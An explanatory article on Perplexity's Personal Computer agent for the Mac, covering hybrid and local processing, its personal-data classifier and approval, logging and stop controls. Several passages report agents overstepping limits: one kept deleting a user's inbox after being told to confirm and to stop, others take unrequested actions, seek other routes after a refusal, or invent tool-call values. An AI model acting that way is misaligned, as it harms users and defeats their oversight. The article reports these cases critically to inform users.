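When a task fails for lack of access, the owner can grant the missing access and try again, starting with the narrowest option. For example, if the agent can't find a document, copying it into the agent's folder is a better first step than turning on Full Disk Access.

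## Keeping private files on the Mac with hybrid compute

When Perplexity announced Personal Computer in March, Srinivas said that the AI processing would run on the company's "secure servers", according to AppleInsider's *Perplexity's Personal Computer lets AI agents access your Mac mini's files*. Cult of Mac questioned how reassuring this was, since an agent on the user's own Mac would still send files and sensitive work through Perplexity's cloud. Server security can keep outsiders from getting a user's contract or tax return, but it doesn't determine what Perplexity itself may do with its copy.

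Giving holiday photos to another company hardly matters, but a lawyer or an accountant who gives it a client's file may break a duty to the client, whatever happens to the file afterwards.

### What Perplexity keeps

By default, Perplexity stores consumers' queries and uses them to train its AI models, according to Anonyome's *Perplexity AI data privacy*. Strac also reports that Perplexity uses consumers' queries to improve its models unless the user changes a setting. One of its examples is a recruiter who pastes in a candidate's entire résumé to get a summary. Both companies sell privacy products, so they have an interest in making the default sound alarming.

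Perplexity's own account is less clear. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Jon Staff, who leads the company's Mac and iPhone engineering, pointed to the opt-out setting and an incognito mode when asked about training. A spokesperson added that Perplexity was "not using it for post training" anywhere, and promised details about consumer accounts later. Post-training is the stage in which a company adapts an existing model, so the statement does not rule out other uses of the data.

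Opting out of training doesn't delete any data. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that Perplexity automatically deletes personal queries after 30 days if it identifies them as sensitive. That report describes Comet, the company's browser, and the same limit may not apply to a file the agent read from the Documents folder. The agent's cloud sandbox can keep a session's files for up to a week.

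Enterprise contracts can include zero-data-retention terms, under which Perplexity would keep nothing. Some contracts may lack these terms, so an employer has to check its own. Anyone whose professional duties depend on how long data is kept should get the retention period from Perplexity in writing before connecting a folder of client files.

### How hybrid compute divides a task

Hybrid compute is Perplexity's attempt to keep sensitive material on the Mac. The company previewed it in June at Computex, a computer trade show in Taiwan. It reached the Mac app on September 1, although LeoDex's *Perplexity Hybrid Inference Splits AI Work Between Device and Cloud* gave July as the launch date.

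A task still begins with the orchestrator in the cloud, but the orchestrator can now give a subtask to a subagent on the Mac, where a local model reads the files and does the work. Perplexity assigns web research, long-term planning and the hardest reasoning to the cloud, and private files and actions on the Mac to the local subagent. "None of those tokens go to the cloud," Staff said, referring to the text that the local model reads or writes.

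The two halves of the task still have to exchange some text, because the orchestrator needs the user's request and the subagent's findings. Perplexity therefore put a checkpoint on the Mac called the Privacy Gate. According to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), it checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs before they reach the cloud. Logs are easy to overlook, but an agent that keeps a client's name out of its prompts could still send it in a log entry about opening "Reyes dismissal letter.pdf".

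The gate relies on a classifier, a small model that labels personal details in the outgoing text. According to Cult of Mac, when the classifier flags something, the app can process that part of the task locally, mask the details and send the rest, refuse the action, or ask the user for consent. Passwords and other credentials, payment card numbers and government IDs get the strictest treatment.

Users can still choose to send flagged material to a frontier model (Voorhees, 2026, *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs*). This is sensible when the classifier has flagged the name of a judge in a published ruling. But it also means the gate often works as a warning, and people who get too many unnecessary warnings tend to stop reading them.

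Masking replaces a detail with a stand-in. "Dana Reyes owes $4,200 on account 5521907" might leave the Mac as "[PRIVATE_PERSON] owes $4,200 on account [ACCOUNT_NUMBER]". According to Perplexity's description, quoted by Hall, the app puts the originals back when the answer returns. To do that, the app has to store which stand-in belongs to which original and use different stand-ins for different people.

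This can go wrong if the cloud model alters a stand-in, or if the task depends on the hidden value. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), a paper on a similar method, measures how many stand-ins the cloud model returns unchanged and tests whether the model can tell which of two disguised dates came first. A label such as "[PRIVATE_DATE]" would fail the second test because it removes the order of events, which is important in a legal dispute about who did what when.

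### A lawyer's brief

One of Perplexity's launch demonstrations showed a lawyer updating a draft brief. The agent used privileged case files on the Mac and public case law from the web, and Perplexity said the agent sent out only anonymised legal questions. The table shows a similar task with invented details. The client, Dana Reyes, managed a laboratory and says her employer dismissed her for reporting a faulty blood test.

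| Step | Where it happens | What Perplexity's servers receive |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer asks the agent to strengthen the argument in the Reyes brief | Mac | The request, with "Reyes" masked if the classifier flags it |
| The orchestrator plans the task | Cloud | Nothing more from the file |
| The lawyer checks which files the app proposes to keep local | Mac | Nothing from inside those files |
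| The local model reads the client's file and picks out the relevant facts | Mac | Nothing |
| The local model turns the facts into a research question | Mac | "Can an employer dismiss someone three weeks after a safety complaint?" |
| Cloud models search for rulings | Cloud | Public case law |
| The local model applies the rulings to the client's facts and edits the brief | Mac | A notice that the step has finished |

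If the research question is too vague, the cloud models will find the wrong cases. But every detail that makes it more useful also makes it easier to work out who the client is. The smaller, local model has to balance usefulness against privacy.

In Perplexity's own demonstration, staff said the lawyer's privileged information "never left the Mac". The demonstration shows how the feature is meant to work, but not how often it fails. Voorhees, who saw the demonstrations, thought the feature would be a big step forward if it worked as advertised, but hadn't tried it.

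### How the classifier finds personal data

Perplexity trained the classifier, PII-Tracer (PII stands for personally identifiable information), with its Secure Intelligence Institute and released it as open source under the name *pplx-pii-masking*. It only labels spans of text and doesn't generate any. Its model card, a public description of the model, gives its size as about 600 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the local models that carry out the tasks have billions.

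It first divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it scores 37 possible tags. One tag means the token isn't personal data. The other 36 cover nine categories: names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, web addresses, dates, account numbers, secrets such as passwords, and other personal information. Each category has four tags, which mark the beginning, middle or end of an item, or a single-token item.

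In "Dana Reyes", the first word should get the tag for the beginning of a name and the second the tag for the end. A final step picks the best-scoring sequence of tags that makes sense, so that a name can't end before it begins. (The report in Gear Live's *Perplexity’s New Mac Feature Tries to Keep Your Private Files* (2026) that the classifier detects 37 kinds of personal data probably comes from a misreading of these tags.)

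Perplexity tested PII-Tracer on synthetic conversations in 13 languages, written for the test. Such tests usually measure recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of the sensitive text that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of the flagged text that is sensitive. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

The model card for Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, a version dated June 8 and compressed to run on Macs, gives results for two benchmarks. On the first, a set of 13,479 documents, the model had 41% precision, 75% recall and an F1 of 53%, counted character by character.

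If those documents contained 1,000 sensitive characters, the classifier would flag about 750 and miss about 250, enough for 15 payment card numbers. It would also flag about 1,080 harmless characters, so only 41% of what it flagged would be sensitive.

On the second benchmark, 47,728 documents from a public collection called ai4privacy, the same classifier had an F1 of 95%.

Part of the gap may come from how much personal data the documents contain. A detector that finds 90% of sensitive characters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 99% if half of the text were sensitive. If only one character in a hundred were sensitive, its precision would fall to 48%, because there would be far more harmless text to flag by mistake. A detector will therefore tend to have much higher precision on test documents written to be full of names and phone numbers than on ordinary correspondence.

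This can't be the whole explanation, because an F1 of 95% requires a recall of at least 90%. The classifier must also have found a larger share of the sensitive text in the ai4privacy documents. Those documents may resemble its training data. According to the card, they come from the collection's validation set, which would normally have a matching training set that Perplexity may have used. High scores also seem common on this kind of test. OpenAI reported an F1 of 96% for its own detector on another ai4privacy set.

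The benchmarks may also disagree about what counts as sensitive. *REDACT* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, points out that earlier public ones don't record whether a text discloses someone's details or only mentions a hypothetical case. A detector that flags the phone number in a made-up example might be scored as right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

The 95% score is a poor basis for trusting the gate with a law firm's files, because the score fell so far on different documents. The 53% isn't necessarily the correct figure for those files either.

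The released classifier may not do any better. Its card includes no benchmark scores, and the June card lists the released classifier as its base model, so the two may be the same apart from the compression. The compression barely affected the score, since the uncompressed June version also scored 53%.

The overall scores also don't show which kinds of data the classifier misses. *REDACT* warns that a high F1 can hide severe failures on particular types, and missing a password is worse than missing a date. A short test included with a server version of Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* illustrates the difficulty. The classifier correctly labelled eight items, seven with a confidence of at least 0.92, but the eighth, a password, got only 0.43. Elsewhere, it wrongly labelled the letters "SSN" (for Social Security number) as an account number, also at about 0.43. A cutoff strict enough to remove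 that false alarm could easily have missed the password too.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares how much personal data each detector finds when it is adjusted to raise a false alarm in only 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. A result like that for PII-Tracer would be more useful to a Mac user than either F1 score, because it would show how much personal data the detector finds when false alarms are rare enough to tolerate.

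Long documents are another risk. The classifier can read 4,096 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words. The server version ignores anything after that without warning unless other software splits the text first. Perplexity has written software that splits text into overlapping pieces so that a name on the boundary isn't lost. The Mac app presumably does the same, but this is worth testing with a long file before relying on it.

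### What the gate can't catch

Some secrets contain no personal data. "We would settle for half of what we are asking" could be the most damaging sentence in the lawyer's file, but it has no name, number or address for the classifier to label. A company's planned acquisition or unreleased design can be equally hard to detect. PII-Tracer also scores how sensitive an entire conversation is, which might help. But the notes for the server version describe this score as weak, and it was low even for text full of personal data.

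For this kind of secret, keeping the entire file local is safer than relying on masking. The AI Corner, a newsletter, offers a sample prompt for a business deal that lists what must stay on the Mac. A list like this is a good idea, but it should name only the kinds of information, because the prompt goes to the orchestrator in the cloud. "Keep everything in the Valuation folder on this Mac" is better than "don't reveal that we would pay $40 million," which may itself disclose the amount.

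The details left in masked text can also identify someone. Suppose the research question mentions a laboratory manager, a faulty blood test and a dismissal in March. If a local newspaper covered the faulty test, those details may be enough to find Reyes. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines how AI agents can combine such clues with public evidence to identify people in redacted interviews and anonymised ChatGPT conversations. It notes that clues build up over a long exchange, even when no single message identifies anyone.

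Other data may never pass through the gate, because the gate runs on the Mac. If the client's file is in Google Drive and the agent has a connector to it, Perplexity's servers can fetch the file directly from Google. Requests typed on an iPhone may also bypass the gate, because a task started there begins in the cloud and the agent uses the Mac when it needs local files. Leaving clients' names out of those requests is safer. The classifier also works on text, so something else has to convert a scanned letter or screenshot into text before the classifier can find a name in it.

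If the classifier misses a private detail once, that detail can be sent to the cloud repeatedly. *CAMP* (2026) explains that agent software commonly sends the full conversation so far each time it calls the model. If the classifier misses a name in the second message of a twenty-message task, the name could go to the cloud 19 times. Starting a new task may then be sensible, since continuing the old one could send the name again.

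### How to notice a mistake

Leaks are hard to spot in the finished work, because the brief will contain the name Dana Reyes whether the app masked and restored it or sent it to the cloud unmasked. A stray "[PRIVATE_PERSON]" in the text is an error, but a fairly harmless one, because it means the app masked the name and failed to put it back.

Mistakes are easier to prevent before the task starts. At that point, the user can review the files the app proposes to keep local and check that it hasn't missed one, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. This review is especially important when the agent works unattended. In another Perplexity demonstration, the agent spent about 40 minutes revising a private equity firm's financial model and presentation without human input.

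While the task runs, the app shows the Mac's processor and memory use. If the processors are nearly idle when the agent is supposed to be reading the client's file, the local model probably isn't reading it. Heavy activity is weaker evidence that the local model is reading the file, because the Mac could be reading one file locally while the agent sends another to the cloud.

A more direct test uses a file about a made-up client. The user can write ten pages or more that include a fake name, card number and password, with one of these on the last page. The file can also include a made-up business secret with no personal details. The user can then ask the agent to summarize it and see what the app flags. If the app misses something, nothing real has leaked, and the user has learned which kinds of information need more care.

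A company's administrators can also set one sensitivity policy for the entire organisation, so that at least some of these decisions aren't left to an employee in a hurry. They can see a full record of what leaves each device too. This record is probably the best way to find what the classifier missed, but someone has to search it, for instance for clients' names, and anything they find will already have left the device.

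### Weaker models and more memory

Keeping work on the Mac usually makes the result worse. When Engadget asked Staff whether Perplexity had compared hybrid compute's output with an all-cloud system's, he said "a fully frontier output is going to almost always be better," but gave no measurements. He described the choice as a sliding scale and argued that some work doesn't need the most powerful models. Local steps also use no credits.

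Staff also told reporters that confidential work is often "the most important to get right", but hybrid compute sends the confidential part of a task to the weaker model. In the Reyes brief, a frontier model finds the rulings, but the local model has to apply them to the client's facts, which is arguably the hardest step. The cloud model can't check that reasoning without seeing the facts, so the lawyer should check it more carefully than the output of an all-cloud task. False alarms send harmless text to the weaker model too.

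Hybrid compute makes more sense when the private step is simple. Finding every date in a client's file or totalling a column of salaries doesn't require a frontier model, and the user can check the answer quickly.

At launch, Perplexity offered three local models: Google's Gemma E4B, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its own adaptation of that Qwen model, which it recommended. (The Perplexity page that Hall quoted listed a different model, Qwen 3.8 27B, so the list in the app is the better guide.) Nuñez asked whether customers had raised concerns about running a Chinese model on their machines. Staff replied that the data stays on the Mac and that Perplexity can evaluate the model itself, because Alibaba has published its weights, or parameters. He also said that a sandbox built into macOS blocks actions that the local agent shouldn't take. Keeping the data on the Mac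 is a good answer to the worry that Alibaba might receive it. The sandbox is useful because the model could still have flaws that Perplexity's evaluation missed.

Perplexity's fact sheet says hybrid compute works on any Mac with Apple silicon (Apple's own processors) and macOS 15 or later, and runs best with at least 32GB of memory. The page that Hall quoted, however, sets a minimum of 24GB. They can both be right if the fact sheet means any Apple processor, not any amount of memory, and 24GB is the minimum while 32GB is recommended.

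The size of the models explains the recommendation. If each of Qwen's 35 billion parameters takes up half a byte, a common degree of compression, the model needs about 17.5GB before any files are loaded. That leaves 6.5GB on a 24GB Mac for macOS, the user's apps and the files being processed, or 14.5GB on a 32GB Mac. Gemma E4B is much smaller and should fit more easily on a 24GB Mac, though it is probably less capable.

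The 24GB minimum rules out the entry-level M6 Mac mini for anyone buying one mainly to keep client files private.

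## Running the whole agent on the Mac

In hybrid compute, a cloud model does the planning, so Perplexity still receives the user's request, even if some details are masked. Local mode, which followed in October, moves the planning to the Mac so the agent can work offline, according to Hall's *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (2026).

### Starting on the Mac

Local mode reverses the order of hybrid compute by starting with the local model, which reads the request, plans the task and opens the files. The agent asks to use the cloud only when it needs the web, an online service or a stronger model. Users who agree can choose from more than 15 cloud models, according to *Perplexity Computer* on the German site ifun.de.

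The order matters when the request itself is secret. Suppose someone types "work out what I can offer Priya for her half of the company". Hybrid compute might mask Priya's name, but it would still send Perplexity the plan to buy out a business partner. In local mode, the request can stay on the Mac.

How private a local task stays depends on what the user agrees to send to the cloud. Perplexity first used this approval system in Portable Computer, its August release for Nvidia hardware. Tom's Guide explains that the software decides which steps need the cloud and the user approves each handoff. Letting a cloud model check a company's accounts means sending it those accounts. Even a web search for "tax on buying out a partner" suggests that the user is considering a buyout. An unattended Mac mini may have nobody nearby to approve a request, so overnight jobs should be ones the Mac can finish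 without the cloud.

Local mode works with Notes, Messages, Mail, Numbers, Excel files and Keynote presentations. For example, it might copy budget figures from a spreadsheet into a project report or a draft reply. Without a connection, it can write the reply but Mail can't send it. Of the four tasks on the earlier to-do list, only the boiler comparison could be finished offline, and only if Mail had already downloaded the two emailed quotes.

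To set up local mode, the user updates the Mac app, downloads one of the supported models and selects the mode. A simple test is to turn off Wi-Fi and give the agent a task with local files, though the app could still upload something once the Mac reconnects. One reader of ifun.de suggested watching for this with Little Snitch, a program that shows which apps are making network connections and can block them. Little Snitch won't usually show what an app sent, because apps encrypt most of their traffic. Local mode also doesn't stop other software on the Mac from uploading files, so if the agent saves its report in iCloud Drive, a copy goes to Apple.

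### The models and their memory

The user can choose between Qwen 3.6 and PPLX Pro, Perplexity's adaptation of it. This Qwen is probably the 35-billion-parameter version that hybrid compute uses. That version is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters to produce each token, which makes it fast for its size. But the Mac has to keep all 35 billion in memory because the next token may use different ones.

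Perplexity recommends 36GB of memory for local mode and 32GB for hybrid compute, though the model itself should take up the same space in both. The difference may come from the context, which is the text the model is working with, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. The model stores some data for every token of context. In hybrid compute it handles one step at a time, but in local mode its context has to cover the entire task.

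Memory may be tight on a 36GB Mac, judging by another company's product. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, offers a coding agent called Junie Local that runs a compressed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The download is about 20GB, and JetBrains asks for an M5 Mac with 64GB of memory. Someone with a 36GB Mac will probably have to close other demanding apps while the agent works.

### Why a small model needs its own harness

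A harness designed for a frontier model can give it long instructions, dozens of tools and a lot of text to process, all of which smaller models handle poorly. Perplexity addressed this in Portable Computer by designing the model and harness together, according to *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026).

The main constraint is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Portable Computer's model, Qwen 3.8 27B, has an advertised window of 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that its performance began to decline beyond 100,000. A conventional harness can use up much of that before the work begins. For example, describing 40 tools in 600 tokens each would take 24,000 tokens, almost a quarter of the usable space.

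Perplexity therefore gave the model a short system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) and only a few core tools. It also rebuilt popular connectors, including Gmail and GitHub, as compact commands that need less explanation.

Other abilities come as skills, sets of instructions and files for one kind of work, such as data analysis. The harness loads a skill when a task needs it and removes it afterwards. Independent research supports this choice. *SkillSmith* (2026) reports pass rates of 36.3% and 28.1% for a local agent running Qwen3.6-27B, and attributes most of the agent's failures to not knowing the software's rules and procedures. Skills can supply that knowledge without filling the context with instructions for every other program.

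When the context still gets too long, the harness summarises it to bring it back under 100,000 tokens (Deutscher, 2026, *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent*). A summary can leave out a figure that the agent needs twenty steps later. For a large folder, it is safer to give the agent several smaller tasks and have it save the results of each in a file.

The harness also checks whether a task is on track and whether the answer is accurate. Small models need such checks because they tend to fill gaps with guesses. In tests reported in *System 1 agents* (2026), local models put invented values into 5.5% to 19.7% of their tool calls. When a request left out a required value, they made one up as much as 62.1% of the time. The paper proposes an alternative that picks values from fixed options, so stressing the problem helps its case. An automatic check might notice that the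 agent is repeating itself, but could easily miss an invented email address that looks real. The user can prevent some of these errors by including addresses, dates and file names in the request.

Portable Computer runs its tools in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and disables itself if the sandbox is unavailable. Nuñez contrasts this with open-source harnesses that run commands with all of the user's permissions by default. The precaution makes sense because a model that sometimes invents values could give a delete command the wrong folder name. On the Mac, local mode also uses sandboxes with limited permissions, but these may not protect a folder that the user has given the agent access to.

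### How well the local agent performs

Perplexity tested Portable Computer on its own Local Knowledge Work Bench, a set of 53 tasks in research, financial analysis and document creation. TechSpot reports the scores for Portable Computer and two other agents, Pi and Hermes. It also reports results on BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent can track down hard-to-find facts on the web, and ParseBench-100, which tests how well an agent extracts the contents of documents.

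| Test | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

The 82.6% is for Qwen 3.8 27B on a DGX Spark. PPLX 27B, which Perplexity trained further to work with its harness, scored 85.4% but used 30% more tokens.

Perplexity wrote the 53 tasks and ran the test itself, so it may have favoured the kinds of work its agent does well. The test is also small. Each task is worth about 1.9 percentage points, so the extra training gained the equivalent of one and a half tasks. If Perplexity ran each task once and marked it as passed or failed, the margin of error on 82.6% would be about 10 points either way. However, the scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so Perplexity probably gave partial credit or averaged several runs, and the margin may be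 smaller. The lead over Pi on this test is therefore weak evidence that Perplexity's harness is better. The leads on the other two tests are much larger, but they show the effect of the harness only if all three agents used the same model.

Outsiders can check a similar project more easily than Perplexity's because Wang and Huang (*Mingbird*, 2026) published their harness for small models, along with the tasks, the scoring program and transcripts of extra experiments. Some of these experiments remove part of the harness to see whether it was helping. Similar tests of Perplexity's harness would show which features are worth having.

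Perplexity also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on tasks they complete by typing commands. The local Qwen model scored 59.6% alone and 73.0% when it could consult Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic. Opus 5 scored 82.4% by itself. Occasional advice closed more than half the gap, and Perplexity estimated that it cost less than using Opus throughout. The 73.0% score doesn't apply to work that must stay private, because the local model has to send the cloud model some information about the problem to get advice.

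By coincidence, Qwen's developers report the same 73.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B without an adviser, in results that LM Studio reproduces. The 13-point difference from Perplexity's figure for the same model presumably comes from the harness, the settings or the limits on each task, so none of these percentages measures the model alone.

Perplexity's knowledge-work scores probably don't carry over to a Mac, because it measured them on a machine with 128GB of memory and an Nvidia graphics processor, and with a newer model than the Qwen 3.6 it offers for local mode. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen's developers give the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 a score of 63.4%, almost 10 points below its successor. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a computer through its screen, it scores 63.9%, compared with 84.3% for the successor. The 35-billion-parameter version may be weaker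 still. Hugging Face's model card *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives it 52.5% or 49.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, depending on the harness.

Perplexity has published some results for the Mac, but they measure speed. Its Lily software, which runs the 35-billion-parameter Qwen on Apple's processors, produced text 1.35 times as fast as a common alternative, according to Open Source For You's *Perplexity Open-Sources Lily Inference Engine*. That test used an M5 Max with 128GB, so a 36GB Mac will probably be slower, and speed says nothing about whether the agent finishes its tasks correctly. The best test for a prospective user is to repeat five or ten jobs they have already done by hand and compare the results. (If the app offers Qwen 3.8 27B, which Perplexity's website listed for hybrid compute, Portable Computer's scores become a somewhat better guide.)

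### Choosing between cloud, hybrid and local

NVIDIA suggests cloud models for complex work and local models for everyday tasks. This is reasonable advice about difficulty, but it leaves out privacy. A better rule begins with the most sensitive thing in the task, whether it is in the files or in the request:

- If the user doesn't mind Perplexity having it, use the cloud. Local mode is still worth trying for easy jobs, such as renaming 400 photos, to save credits.
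- If it must stay on the Mac but affects only a simple part of the task, use hybrid compute.
- If it runs through the entire task, or the request would give it away, use local mode.
- If it must stay on the Mac and the reasoning about it is hard, a person should do that reasoning. Local mode can help to find and format the material.

Some evidence supports hybrid compute's place in this rule. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) observes that private content often requires only narrow reasoning. It tests a related method in which a cloud model writes a program that runs on the user's device, and a small local model interprets the private data for that program. Adding the local model raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points.

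Researching and writing a report on heat pump subsidies in five countries, for example, should be done in the cloud. The sources are public, so the task is not at all sensitive, and it is difficult because they are in several languages and the rules have exceptions.

A shop owner who wants to compare her prices with her competitors' needs both public and private data. In a Perplexity demonstration that Voorhees attended, a business owner started similar research from her iPhone, and the agent combined it with private pricing data on her Mac. Hybrid compute suits this task well because cloud models can search the competitors' websites, and the local model only has to match their prices to the rows of a spreadsheet. The shop owner should keep her profit margins out of the request.

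The third task, which Perplexity demonstrated on a DGX Spark, is to find unnecessary fees in a folder of tax forms and investment statements. Nearly every page shows income or account numbers, so little of the folder can safely go to the cloud, but finding and copying the fees is fairly easy. The user can run the task in local mode with Wi-Fi off and ask for the file name and page number of each fee, which makes invented fees easy to spot. If one fund's fee looks high, they can later ask a cloud model what similar funds normally charge without showing it the statements.

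## Approving, checking and stopping the agent's actions

Local mode can keep files private, but an agent with no internet connection can still delete the wrong folder. Perplexity promised other controls for such mistakes. In March it said the agent would ask before sensitive actions, every session would produce a full audit trail, and a kill switch would let the user stop the agent. In April it added that users could undo the agent's actions, and that sensitive steps in a task sent from an iPhone would require two-factor authentication.

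Suppose a freelance translator asks the agent to spend the night filing the day's invoices, chasing clients who haven't paid, and clearing out the Downloads folder. She could fix a misfiled invoice in a minute, but she might lose a client if the agent sent a stern reminder to someone who had already paid.

### When the agent asks first

Early reports differed on whether the user would have to confirm every action, as the news site OODA Loop said, or only sensitive ones, as The Next Web said. The released product asks the user to confirm only a few kinds of action.

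Adversa AI gives the most detailed list of actions that need the user's approval. It says a tool called confirm_action makes the agent wait for approval before it sends an email, posts a message, buys something or deletes something. Adversa AI took most of this from Perplexity's own documents, so the list describes how Perplexity designed the approval prompts but not how reliably they appear. The table also shows whether the user can undo each action, which depends on how files, email and payments work.

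| Action | Does the agent ask first? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Browse the web, run code in the cloud or start subagents | No | There is usually nothing to undo, but the credits are gone |
| Rename or move a file | Not on Adversa AI's list | Yes, with a record of the old name and location |
| Overwrite a document | Not on Adversa AI's list | Only from an earlier version or a backup |
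| Delete a file or an email | Yes | Usually only while it is still in the Trash |
| Send an email or post a message | Yes | Not once someone has read it |
| Buy something | Yes | That depends on the seller |

Overwriting is the most worrying omission. If the agent overwrites the figures in the translator's invoice spreadsheet with wrong ones, she may be worse off than if it had deleted the file, because she would notice a missing file sooner.

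Adversa AI also reports that confirm_action "does not restrict connector-initiated workflows". For example, a new email in Gmail might start a workflow that looks up an invoice and replies to the client. This could mean that the workflow starts without approval but the agent still asks before replying, or that the reply is also sent without approval. The first interpretation seems more likely, because the same profile says that publishing a website through a connector requires approval.

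Perplexity's support page *What is Computer?* gives the example of a request to research competitors, make slides and email them to the team, "all without you lifting a finger between steps". The agent may treat an explicit request to send something as approval, or the page may leave out the approval prompt.

A user can test whether the agent asks before sending email by setting up a workflow that replies to messages from their own second address, then sending a message from that address. If the reply arrives without an approval prompt, the connector needs a stricter setting, and the "Always ask" option is meant for this. Adversa AI's profile probably predates that option.

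*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents may look for another way to do a task after the user refuses a request. This is helpful when the agent can do the job without a particular file. But if the translator refuses an email to a client because she doesn't want to contact that client at all, the agent might try Messages instead, so she should also tell it her reason.

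### What the log records

The Next Web reported that Perplexity promised a full audit trail for a product aimed at individual subscribers. The same article listed audit logs as an addition in the enterprise version, so Perplexity apparently had two kinds of record in mind. Adversa AI's profile likewise describes a basic activity history for individual subscribers and structured logs for enterprise customers.

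Even some enterprise customers don't qualify for audit logs. Perplexity's *Audit Logs* says that an organisation needs at least 50 seats or one user on the Enterprise Max plan. A translation agency with five ordinary Enterprise seats could qualify by upgrading one of them to Enterprise Max.

Each entry in these logs records the time, the type of event, and the user's email and IP addresses. Perplexity sends the entries in real time to a web address that the customer controls, so the customer has its own copy if something goes wrong on the Mac. Perplexity says the logs include "agent steps", but the only agent event it lists is an action in Comet. It lists none for renaming a file on a Mac or sending a text through Messages. Those steps might appear inside other entries, or the list might be out of date, so an administrator should check that the logs record them before relying on the logs.

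Individual users can check their activity history in a similar way. They can ask the agent to read one file, rename another, create a third, draft an email and open a website, then see which actions appear in the history.

A model writes the summary at the end of a task and can leave out a step or describe one wrongly, so the summary is not a substitute for the history. The translator can also check records that other software keeps, such as her Sent folder, the Trash and Comet's browsing history. She can sort a folder by modification date to see which files changed overnight.

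### What the user can undo

Heise online reported Perplexity's claim that users can undo the agent's actions, but commented that it remained to be seen how this would work in practice.

To undo an action, the software needs a record of how things were before and control over whatever changed. It can change a renamed invoice back if it recorded the old name, and it can restore an overwritten spreadsheet only if it kept the old contents. It can't undo a sent email because it doesn't control the recipient's copy.

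Users can also branch a saved cloud session, according to SiliconANGLE. Branching could help recover a half-finished analysis, but it wouldn't restore a file on the Mac.

Mistakes are also harder to undo when later steps depend on them. If the agent files a paid invoice under "unpaid" and then sends a reminder, the translator can move the invoice back in seconds, but the client has already read the reminder.

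She therefore needs a backup that doesn't depend on Perplexity. Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, can recover earlier versions of files. Another copy is safest on a drive that isn't connected while the agent works, since an agent that can delete files on the Mac might be able to damage a connected drive too.

### Stopping the agent

Cult of Mac described the kill switch as a way to shut the system down immediately, but objected that the switch and the audit trail leave it to the user to watch for problems. That is a particular problem for a product meant to work while its owner sleeps. If the agent starts sending bad reminders at two in the morning and the translator wakes at seven, the switch can stop only the reminders that haven't been sent yet.

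A stop button is still much better than a typed request to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. A model processes both instructions as text to take into account. A proper stop control works outside the model and blocks its further requests.

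According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, Comet users can watch the agent's steps in a sidebar and pause or stop it at any time, but they have little chance to correct it while it works. The translator could stop the agent if it opened the wrong website, but might then have to start the task again.

Shutting down the Mac may not stop all of Personal Computer's work, because subagents in the cloud can keep working through connectors. The kill switch should stop work both on the Mac and in the cloud. An owner can test this by asking the agent to research 30 towns and save a note on each in Google Drive, then using the kill switch partway through and checking whether new notes keep appearing. Scheduled tasks need a separate test, because stopping one run may not cancel the next.

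Running out of credits doesn't stop a task for good either. Perplexity says active tasks pause, then resume automatically when credits are available. A task the translator has forgotten could therefore start again when her monthly credits arrive.

The two-factor check that AppleInsider described for iPhone tasks protects against someone else giving the agent orders. It confirms who is asking, but not whether the action is a good idea. It may also do little to stop someone holding the translator's unlocked phone if the codes arrive on that phone.

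### Why people approve too much

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. Alpert (2025), a software engineer, finds it unnerving when people let coding agents run any command, but admitted to usually clicking approve when an agent asks. After too many prompts, people tend to approve without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through without individual approval. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 of the 105, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do to the user's files. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report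 a prompt that works.

Yan's experiment put 113 people from outside the software industry in charge of an agent during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones, and 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. The unrequested action they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But about a third also let the agent read their private messages.

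People in the experiment approved many actions they hadn't asked for, even though the session took only about 11 minutes and they hadn't had time to get tired. They may have been less careful because nothing real was at stake. The results don't show that more prompts lead to more careless approvals, since the session was short and the group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions.

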